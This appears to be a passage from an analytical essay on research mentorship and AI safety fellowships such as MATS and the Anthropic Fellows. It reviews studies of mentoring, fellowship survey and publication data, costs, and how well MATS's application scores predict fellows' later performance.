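Students also learn from their mentors how to get a paper into a leading journal. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, analysed 6.1 million papers published in 386 journals between 1960 and 2012. In many sciences, the senior author is listed last. The researchers called a last author "new" if that person had never published in the journal before, and "chaperoned" if that person had published there only as a more junior author.

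For each journal, they divided the number of chaperoned last authors by the number of new ones. They then shuffled the order of names on every paper, recalculated the ratio and divided the real ratio by the shuffled one. A result above 1 means that scientists moved from junior author to last author more often than expected by chance. The average was 0.73 in mathematics, 0.91 in physics, 1.01 in chemistry, 1.21 in medicine and 1.41 in biology. It was 1.68 for *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, which publish work from all fields.

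About 10% of scientists with one junior publication in *Nature* later appeared there as last author, compared with nearly 20% of those with four. The scientists with four may have learned how to write for the journal, become known to its editors, or been better scientists to begin with. The data include no rejected papers, so they cannot show whether *Nature* turned down newcomers more often. New last authors' papers in *Nature* received only half as many citations as those of experienced ones, whereas they should have been unusually good if editors had held newcomers to a higher standard. This is at best suggestive evidence against simple favouritism, because citations also depend on how well known an author is.

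Much AI safety research appears on arXiv, on forums and at conferences, where the unwritten customs are different and a newcomer can often publish without an editor's approval. The low figure for mathematics is not good evidence for Levine's hope that outsiders can enter through open problems, because mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the last name on a paper does not identify a senior author.

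### Counting co-authors as mentors

Dissertation records list supervisors, but nobody keeps a similar record of informal mentors. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan tried to identify informal mentors from author lists, and journal readers soon objected.

The preprint *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (2019) treated scientists as junior for seven years after their first paper and senior after that. If a junior and a senior scientist in the same discipline and at the same American institution wrote a paper together, the senior one counted as a mentor. This rule produced 2.5 million pairs. The preprint measured the quality of mentorship by how many citations or collaborators the mentors had.

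They matched protégés on characteristics such as discipline, gender, university rank and number of mentors. Protégés with more highly cited mentors went on to receive up to 36% more citations for papers written without those mentors, which the preprint calls a causal effect. It also reports that protégés with more women among their mentors had up to 35% less impact afterwards. Women who mentored women rather than men received on average 18% fewer citations for the papers they wrote with their protégés. The researchers suggested that women who stay in science might do better with male mentors.

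*Nature Communications* published a version on 17 November 2020, with a survey of some of the scientists to support using co-authorship as a measure of mentorship. Two days later the journal announced an investigation, and on 21 December the researchers retracted the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020). Three independent experts had agreed with critics that co-authorship does not establish mentorship, and noted that nobody had validated the measure of mentorship quality. In the *Retraction Note* (2020), the researchers accept these problems but maintain that their findings about co-authorship itself still hold.

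A citation gap between papers does not show that women mentor badly, because readers may, for example, cite women's work less regardless of its quality or what the authors taught one another. The study also left out everyone who stopped publishing. If women mentors help other women stay in science, as the researchers acknowledged, much of their contribution would not appear in its results.

Anyone using AI safety papers to find out who mentored whom would face the same difficulty. At MATS, some of a fellow's best help may come from a research manager or another fellow who never appears on the paper, while a senior co-author may have contributed only a dataset and one round of comments. Roytburg and Miller's network of safety and ethics authors therefore can't show who taught whom, because it only records co-authorship.

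### Assigning mentors by lottery

Ma and colleagues say that random assignment is impossible in real-world settings because it could harm students' careers. A committee of the American Economic Association avoided this problem by randomising access to an extra opportunity. Its mentoring workshop, CeMENT, was for women in junior faculty posts at institutions where promotion depends heavily on research. A lottery decided which applicants could attend. Those who lost kept their jobs and any mentors they already had, and served as a control group.

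Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, reported interim results from what they believed was the first randomised trial of mentoring in academia. After five years, women who attended the 2004 workshop averaged three more publications than the control group and 0.4 more grants from two large US government funders, and they were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top-tier journal. In the combined 2004 and 2006 groups, the differences after three years were smaller but still statistically significant.

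*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that the advantage lasted. Women who had attended were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure (a permanent post) at one of the world's top 30 or 50 institutions for economics.

Because a lottery decided who attended, selection is unlikely to explain these differences. The trial is therefore the best evidence here that help from senior people can change a research career. It cannot show how much of the effect came from teaching, sponsorship or meeting other participants. It also does not show that eminent mentors are better than ordinary ones, since it compared a workshop with no workshop. And because the number of tenured posts at top institutions is limited, some of the women may have gained posts that would otherwise have gone to other economists.

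The economists in the trial already had doctorates and faculty jobs, and the workshop aimed to help them win tenure. Most AI safety fellows are still learning to do research and may need much more of a mentor's time. The trial is more relevant to people a few years further into their careers, such as former fellows who can already run a project but do not know how to get a grant or a permanent job. For them, a modest amount of a senior researcher's time might have a lasting effect.

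The women in CeMENT had all asked for mentoring. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment at a sales call centre that shows why this could matter. In one part of the experiment, the firm assigned mentors at random among all its new employees, whether or not they wanted one. In the other, it assigned mentors at random only among those who had opted in.

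Mentoring raised productivity when it was compulsory, but the gain among volunteers was negligible. An earlier draft, *Treatment and Selection Effects of Formal Workplace Mentorship Programs* (2022), reports that compulsory mentoring raised employees' revenue by 18% over their first six months. The least productive employees had the most to gain from a mentor but tended not to volunteer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all employees start with similar sales. The 60% who would volunteer gain 2% from having a mentor, and the other 40% gain 42%. Mentoring everyone would raise revenue by

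0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 42% = 18%,

but an experiment limited to volunteers would find a gain of only 2%. A firm that ran such a pilot might cancel a valuable programme.

Fellowships choose their participants even more narrowly, because people must apply and mentors then take the most promising. If research worked like telephone sales, this selection would give mentoring to the people who need it least. But the employees who missed out in the experiment had declined a mentor, whereas rejected applicants have often spent many hours trying to get one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about capable people who never apply, perhaps because they doubt they would get in, than about rejected applicants.

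The value of the work also differs between call centres and AI safety research. In a call centre, a large improvement by a weak employee may bring in as much in sales as a small one by a star. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work in AI safety, making one of them 5% better could be worth more than making an average newcomer 40% better. Those who favour strict selection could then accept the call-centre result and still give their time to the strongest applicants.

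## What AI safety fellowships change for the people they admit

No AI safety fellowship has reported admitting people by lottery, as CeMENT did, so most of the evidence about what fellowships do comes from asking former fellows. MATS published one such survey in 2024, with replies from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four cohorts. Of the respondents, 72% valued their mentors and 82% valued their peers. So more valued other newcomers than the senior researchers they had presumably applied to learn from, but these percentages don't show how much they benefited from either.

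In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Kidd cites further results from that survey. Of the respondents, 78% said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance that a paper would never have existed could honestly answer "possibly", so the number of extra papers may be much lower than the figure suggests. Some alumni said that MATS had brought publication forward, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more. Kidd also quotes Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus, who thinks that something like the group's agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

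MATS has since become a much larger programme. Its call for summer 2026 applicants listed 446 past fellows, more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. MATS now reports over 215 publications and 17,000 citations, with 59 publications cited at least 59 times each. Citations have more than doubled while publications have grown by less than half, so many of the new citations are probably to older papers.

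By contrast, the reported share of alumni working in the field has fallen. MATS used to say that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 worked on "AI safety", and now says that 75% of those from before 2026 work on "AI alignment, transparency, and security". Because the description changed, the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The newer figure also includes people who have had less time to find a job.

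### What alumni credit

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Asked what the programme had done for them, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from staff. MATS concludes that connections and CVs mattered most and skills less, although more alumni mentioned skills than either of the others. Still, CVs, connections and references are all closer to sponsorship than to teaching, and together they received 75 mentions, so alumni seem to credit sponsorship more often.

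The survey's employment figures are not usable. They imply that about 95% of respondents from the fourth cohort onwards worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies. Someone on a company's safety team might count towards both figures, but the survey also puts all 18 respondents from the latest group at leading companies, which is hard to believe. MATS's commentary on the same survey gives the share at safety organisations as only 50 to 80%, or a little more.

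### How many fellows publish

Publications are easier to check because anyone can look them up. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS staff tracked the later publications of fellows from the fifth to ninth cohorts. The table combines the two groups that MATS lists for most cohorts.

| MATS cohort | Fellows followed | Published at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 51 | 65% |
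| Sixth | 75 | 76% |
| Seventh | 73 | 77% |
| Eighth | 96 | 59% |
| Ninth | 87 | 14% |

Fellows in the ninth cohort had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for those in the sixth, so the ninth cohort's low figure is not a sign of decline.

These records can also be used to check roughly whether successful alumni are more likely to answer surveys. In the 2025 survey, 78% of respondents from the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts reported a publication, while MATS's tracking found one for 73% of all the fellows it followed from those cohorts. The difference is small, but it would probably be larger if both were measured at the same date, because the tracking ran for longer. Survey figures for employment could be more distorted than those for publications, because people who have left the field have little reason to answer a survey about it.

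Anthropic says over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. It originally wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. That cohort was planned for 10 to 15 people and had six months, while current fellows have four. The lower rate may reflect less time, a larger and more varied intake, or recent projects that are not yet public.

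Fellows publish partly because programmes tell them to. OpenAI, for example, expects each of its fellows to finish with a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026). A high publication rate is useful evidence that beginners can complete a supervised project, but it shows little about the value of their work. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. A publication count would give this work, which Anthropic calls a key component of the safeguards on some of its deployed models, the same weight as a paper nobody uses.

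### Where alumni work

The largest collection of career data, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. Clay estimates that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but were not explicitly on a safety team.

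Clay calls the 80% figure directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who was working in AI safety. When a reader was surprised by the result, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". The figure could change a lot depending on the definition. A strict one might exclude a security engineer at an AI company, or a fellow who has moved on to another fellowship.

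Such repeat fellows are common. In Clay's data, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 of them had done one after the fellowship he was studying. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, 20% of fellows went on to another, compared with 7% at MATS. Clay thinks repeating fellowships is not very efficient. A commenter disagrees, arguing that a fellowship combines funding and mentoring for a career change, and that some people need six months of it while others need three.

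It is tempting to see Clay's 80% as confirmation of MATS's earlier figure, but both probably leave out people who left the field. Clay could find only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who now works in banking may not bother. To see how much missing people can matter, suppose that a survey has MATS's 2024 response rate of 46%, and that 80% of those who reply work in the field. If *q* is the share among those who don't reply, the true share is

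0.46 × 80% + 0.54 × *q*.

The share working in the field could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the non-respondents do, to 91%, if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone cannot narrow the range.

Other programmes give less detail. According to Thomas-Walters, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such roles or give the number of graduates. Talos, a European policy fellowship, reports that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) are in relevant work. Anthropic has the clearest measure because it knows whom it employs. Over 35% of fellows from its past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, though that share depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire as well as on how good the fellows are.

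### What would have happened anyway

Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, examined whether 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, Astra, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows, had compared their fellows with similar people who did not get in. She used AI to search their materials and then checked each figure herself. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The closest study she found, by Fodor and Tidmarsh in 2024, was of people who attended effective altruism conferences.

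Programmes instead ask participants what difference the programme made. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, one fellow credits the fellowship with "a big counterfactual impact" on a project called Deep Ignorance. The fellow says that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led to more effort to get the work in front of people at leading AI companies. This is a believable account of a real benefit, but it concerns who saw the research and leaves open whether the research would have existed without the fellowship.

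Thomas-Walters is especially struck that 30% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. She may be right about many of them, but some may have been willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way to get a mentor, and the programme would have changed a great deal for them.

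She also points out that placing a fellow in a job adds to the field only if the fellow would not otherwise have got such a job and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants tests only the first condition. Testing the second would require asking employers who else was on the shortlist. A fellowship that adds no one to the field could still help employers by saving them the work of finding the same person.

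Her proposed study would use records that programmes already have. Suppose that a programme gives each applicant a score *s* and admits those at or above a cutoff *c*, and let *Y* be 1 for anyone working full-time on AI safety 18 months later and 0 for everyone else. People just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so the effect of admission on them is roughly

(average *Y* for *s* just above *c*) − (average *Y* for *s* just below *c*).

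Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't require a lottery, and most of the outcome data could come from LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores this way.

Small samples are the main practical difficulty. If 70% of 20 people just above the cutoff ended up in the field, compared with 50% of 20 just below it, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points. With 100 people on each side, the margin would fall to about 13 points. Few fellowships have that many applicants near their cutoff, so Thomas-Walters wants them to pool their data.

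A study of MATS would also have to deal with many small cutoffs rather than one, because mentors rank their own applicants, though each mentor's waiting list could provide a comparison group. Applicants who narrowly miss a place may well go to another fellowship. The study would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best programme, which could be small even if fellowships in general help a lot.

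Others in the discussion object that applicants near the cutoff are the wrong people to study, because if three fellows in a cohort produce most of its value, the effect on the last person admitted hardly matters. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the cutoff. Both points are reasonable, and the study she proposes could not decide between them because it has no comparison group for the strongest applicants. It would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

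Kidd argues that counterfactual hiring is the wrong test, because MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Researchers could test that too, by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field. He opposes a lottery because he thinks powerful AI may be only a few years away and weaker fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who are volunteers and choose whom they work with. These objections are serious, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants.

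Some of the missing evidence may exist but be unpublished. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and published none of the results. ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, has said it will aim to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

Comparing the alumni of different programmes doesn't show how much each programme changed them, because some programmes are far more selective than others. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. A commenter on the assessment recalls that the camp admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, whereas MATS admitted about 3% in 2023. If MATS alumni do better, the difference in admissions could be enough to explain it.

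### What a place costs

While raising money for its 2026 programmes, MATS estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. A summer 2026 fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, which left $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and everything else. That estimate is too low for winter 2027, when the stipend and basic computing budget come to $43,200 before housing. MATS allows fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, or $48,000 over three months.

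Anthropic doesn't publish a total, but Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States. That comes to roughly $65,000 over about 17 weeks, and computing at $15,000 a month adds $60,000. Neither programme's figure includes the mentors' time, which may be the most expensive part.

A funder needs to know the cost of each additional researcher rather than each fellow. If a place costs *C*, raises a fellow's chance of working in the field by *Δ*, and a share *d* of the jobs gained would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the cost is

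*C* ÷ (*Δ* × (1 − *d*)).

At $40,800 a place, each additional researcher costs about $82,000 if the fellowship raises a participant's chance of becoming one by 50 percentage points (*Δ* = 0.5), and $408,000 if it raises it by 10 (*Δ* = 0.1). These figures assume that none of the jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good (*d* = 0). If half of them would have, both figures double. The existing alumni data are consistent with either value of *Δ*, so nobody can say whether fellowships are cheap or expensive for what they achieve.

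### Which research fellows take up

A fellowship can also change what people work on, even if they would have entered the field without it. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects the projects and streams on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels each by theme. Garg, who had been applying for research posts in the field, describes a fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu". Mentors offer projects they expect to be worth doing, and newcomers choose from those.

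Mentors in Anthropic's programme offer projects in interpretability, AI control, security, model welfare, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check unaided) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it). The priorities of OpenAI's programme overlap with these but also include ethics and privacy. An applicant who wants to study the present harms of AI may therefore find more opportunities to do so at OpenAI than the division between the safety and ethics communities would suggest.

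SPAR had the widest range of projects in spring 2026, when it had just opened its programme to biosecurity and to any other project that might help the arrival of very powerful AI go well. In one project, two researchers at Berkeley wanted to detect signs of deception inside a model before it acts. Another looked at how other kinds of regulation might inform the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But most of what fellowships offer is still research. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* and Topaz and colleagues both criticise this imbalance.

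Conference papers offer a comparison with the wider field. One group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception, and 9 about AI control.

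Fellowships therefore seem to direct people towards some topics that rarely appear at conferences, especially AI control. This could be one of their more useful effects if mentors are right about which topics are neglected. But the classifier assigned each paper to a single topic, so it may have counted some control research as monitoring or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Much safety research also appears only as preprints, workshop papers or forum posts.

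The same group searched the papers for the organisations behind them. MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The counting rules helped MATS, because a fellowship could get credit for a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgements, while a company got credit only if its own researchers led the work. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

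Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the group could retrieve, only 150 had a verified link to any of the safety organisations, fellowships or funders it was tracking. The search could miss a mentor thanked deep in an appendix, so the true number is higher. Even so, most people now publishing safety research at these conferences probably got there without a fellowship, though many would have had a doctoral supervisor instead.

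## How well applications predict good research

Fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies, so the case for strict selection depends on whether they reject the right people. Programmes rarely find out, because they don't keep track of the applicants they reject.

### Acceptance rates

MATS says it selects about 4 to 7% of applicants, which fits the figures Kidd gave for summer 2025. Pivotal Research estimates that it accepts about 3% and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. One applicant who received offers from ERA and SPAR believed that ERA accepted about 1% of applicants and SPAR about 18%.

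These rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into the field, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people all applied to the same five programmes, each with 40 places, every programme would accept 4% of them, but up to 20% would get a place somewhere.

### An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions

The most detailed evidence on selection is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and is not on MATS's website, and MATS seems to have made no public statement about it. It is probably genuine, since it draws on applications and mentors' ratings that only MATS would hold, and its figures for the size of the summer 2026 cohort match those on MATS's website. One analysis, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits some of the work to someone called Sanyu, and Sanyu Rajakumar runs MATS's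 application process, according to MATS's profile of him. The publication counts by cohort and the 2025 alumni survey come from the same website as the collection, so the same caution applies to them.

The collection also contains careless mistakes, and its tables deserve more trust than its summaries. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's is growing, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The notes mention a file of instructions for Claude, so an AI model may have done much of the work.

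According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. In earlier rounds the streams had mostly reviewed their own applicants. This time a language model first screened out people who clearly fell short, about 10% of the total, and then graded the others against written criteria. On the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants had chosen, the grades produced a composite score:

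composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the grade for technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The system also multiplied the grade for research skills by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was adjacent to the streams they wanted to join, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An excellent researcher from a distant field could therefore lose 0.8 points from a composite score that ran from 0 to 4. This adjustment helps mentors find people who can start quickly, but it also favours newcomers who resemble the researchers already there, which critics of the field's insularity complain about.

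The overview says that about the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors. The detailed count is 804, of whom 638 had chosen the empirical track, so the smaller figure probably describes only that track. Mentors interviewed, tested or otherwise considered 519 people and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these, 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted, and that 37% of these joined the stream they had ranked first.

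The language model also recommended which applicants each stream should consider. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams almost never ranked applicants the model recommended rejecting, but ranked only about 3% of those it recommended considering. The first result is less impressive because the streams had seen the model's recommendations.

### What predicted mentors' ratings

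Three statistics measure how well applications predicted what came later. One is the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a score separates two groups. For admitted and rejected applicants, it is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every admitted applicant scored higher than every rejected one.

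Rank correlations, like the one between mentors' and mentees' citations, run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. *R*² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction explains. Guessing the average rating for every fellow gives an *R*² of 0%, and predicting every rating exactly gives 100%.

The table combines results from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. CodeSignal is the company that runs the coding test.

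| MATS cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (rank correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by application features (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get in, but once admitted, their mentors rated them no higher than other fellows. Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows with both a test score and a mentor rating. Across all three cohorts combined, the correlation between score and rating was about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so a strong positive relationship among the fellows is very unlikely.

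The features in the last column included the coding score, level of education and the number of skills at each level of experience. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, they also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The overview concludes that application features explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in ratings, although it reports 34% for the eighth cohort. An earlier analysis of that cohort had found less than 25%, and the overview's conclusion may repeat that result.

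Even so, the table probably overstates how well the features would predict new fellows' ratings. A formula with many inputs can fit a small group partly by chance. With nine inputs and 55 fellows, chance alone would explain about 17% of the variation on average. If the analysis used five inputs for the seventh cohort and nine for the others, as its description suggests, a standard correction for this reduces the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

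Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of good research too. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities: skill in their subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one overall score captured 60 to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. If the qualities were unrelated, it would capture only a little over a quarter. Good fellows may simply be good at everything, but the paper suggests a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by one quality rates the others highly as well. Some mentors may also be stricter than others. If such differences caused half the variation in ratings, even a perfect application could explain only the other half.

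*Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth to the ninth cohort. These figures support neither Kidd's claim that rising ratings showed fellows were getting better nor Habryka's claim of decline. Mentors may also judge fellows against other recent fellows, which would keep the average steady even if quality changed.

Publications depend less on one mentor's opinion. When checked against MATS's publication records, formulas for predicting which fellows in a cohort would publish had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, and the most useful feature was the reviewers' score for earlier publications. But the analysis tested each formula on the same 21 to 87 fellows it was built from, so predictions for new fellows would probably be less accurate.

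MATS used a language model's grades to decide which applicants reached the mentors before anyone knew how well those grades predicted fellows' performance. The summer 2026 fellows had not yet been rated. In a retrospective test, simple counts of skills that a language model extracted from old CVs explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained about 17%. The comparison is unfair to the newer system, which uses much more than these counts.

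### Why fellows' results understate prediction

These weak relationships were measured among people who had already passed a demanding selection. Fellows differ much less than applicants do, which leaves less variation for any test to explain (an effect called range restriction).

Suppose a programme admits the top 5% of applicants on a score that correlates at 0.5 with later performance across all applicants. If both measures follow bell curves, the correlation among those admitted is only about 0.21. The score would then explain about 4% of the variation in performance among those admitted, compared with 25% among all applicants.

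Selecting on several qualities can weaken the relationship further. Applicants admitted with poor coding scores must have had some other strength, such as an excellent research record. Suppose coding scores and research records are unrelated among applicants, each has a correlation of 0.4 with performance, and the programme admits the top 5% on their sum. Among the fellows, the correlation between coding scores and performance falls to about 0.09. If the correlations among applicants were instead 0.2 for coding and 0.5 for research records, it would be about −0.15, so better coders would tend to perform worse among the fellows even though they would tend to perform better among all applicants.

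MATS found something close to this, so its coding test may be useful for choosing among applicants but have too much influence on the final choice. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence better supports giving it less weight, because the results cannot show what would happen if MATS stopped testing coding altogether.

The composite score has the same problem. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whom mentors would rank among all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who applied to particular streams. The higher figure is inflated because people with low scores rarely reached a mentor who could have ranked them. Range restriction affects the lower figure.

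Anthropic and OpenAI researchers gave applicants to their shared stream a five-hour engineering task, which 87 people completed. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the task results, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. These 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence about the whole applicant pool.

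### Good candidates with low scores

A programme can learn more about how well its selection works by letting through some people who miss the bar. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three routes by which people with low composite scores could reach MATS mentors in summer 2026. One route admitted 14 people with high coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had qualified in the normal way. Another 14 people had failed the central assessment but taken part in Nanda's training phase, and mentors ranked eight of them. Most of these rankings came through Nanda's own process, so he had seen several weeks of their work.

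The groups are small, and being ranked by a mentor is not the same as doing good research. Still, Nanda evidently wanted people whom the central assessment would have turned away. MATS also tried a test of research taste on nearly 400 applicants. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, applicants flagged for misusing AI tools formed a separate category. They tended to score well on the test, but mentors rarely ranked them. The test predicted rankings with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite for the same people. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds no single measure that clearly improves on the composite.

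The analysis nevertheless recommends a strict minimum, at about the 30th to 40th percentile of the empirical applicants who reach mentors, and claims that this would exclude nobody with a real chance. The figures in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradict that claim. Mentors ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth by composite and 30% of those in the third tenth, but fewer than 2% of those in the fourth. A minimum at the 30th percentile would have cut 32 of the 130 people mentors ranked in this group, about a quarter. Many of the 32 probably came through the special routes, in which case the minimum would work only if it left those routes open.

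### How many of the best a 5% intake misses

The share of good candidates that a selective programme misses depends on how closely its assessments follow later performance. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, the programme takes the 100 highest scorers, and scores and later performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*. The table shows how many of the applicants who would have performed best are rejected.

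| Correlation *r* | Of the best 100, missed | Of the best 20, missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 95 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1 |

Nobody knows *r* for MATS. The corrected figures for its eighth and ninth cohorts correspond to correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 among fellows, and the correlation among applicants should be higher because of range restriction. But those formulas used the weights that fit best in hindsight, which selectors cannot know in advance. If *r* is between 0.5 and 0.7, a 5% intake misses most of the best 100 and about half of the best 20.

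Selection would still be far better than a lottery. At *r* = 0.5 it finds 24 of the best 100 instead of five, so supporters of strict selection are right that applications carry useful information. If the programme doubled its intake to 200, it would find about 14 more of the best 100, which is more than half as many as it found with the first hundred places.

Better assessment could help as much as adding places. A programme with 100 places and a correlation of 0.7 finds 39 of the best 100, about as many as one with 200 places and a correlation of 0.5. Nanda's five-week online phase, which MATS (2025) also scheduled for summer 2026, is an attempt to judge people more accurately before they take up a place.

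The calculation assumes that everyone would agree on who is best, but MATS mentors do not. Interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills. Some of the people one stream misses may suit another. If a few people produce most of the value, as both camps believe, the numbers in the table stay the same, but each miss among the best 20 loses more value.

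### What applying costs

The applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer had scored full marks on its coding test, and knew of people who got in with 480 out of 600. They also applied to six other programmes that year. The seven applications took about 60 hours in total and led to three offers, from SPAR, ERA and Astra.

Promising candidates can spend more time applying than others, because they get more interviews. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes 31 hours of work on an application to the summer 2024 round. Twelve mentors invited its author to interview, and nine of those interviews fell in one week. Five mentors wanted to accept the author, who took another opportunity instead.

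MATS has since tried to reduce the time applicants spend. MATS (2026) told summer applicants that most people finished the general form in one to two hours. Later stages still add hours, and for winter 2027 MATS allows three to five hours for the coding assessment alone. If each of the 804 people who reached mentors in summer 2026 had spent 22 hours applying, the total would be about 17,700 hours, or 140 for every offer. These applicants probably spent less than that, but the estimate excludes the time spent by everyone rejected earlier.

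Pivotal shortened its own application after building a calculator to help people decide whether to apply. The main form should now take less than an hour, and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes. The calculator estimates the value of applying as

*p* × (*F* + *I* − *A*) + *V* − *h* × *w*.

Here *p* is the chance of acceptance, *F* the value of the fellowship's pay and benefits, *I* the value of everything else the applicant would gain, and *A* what they would earn otherwise. *V* is the value of what they learn by applying, fixed at £10, *h* the hours the application takes, and *w* the value of an hour of their time.

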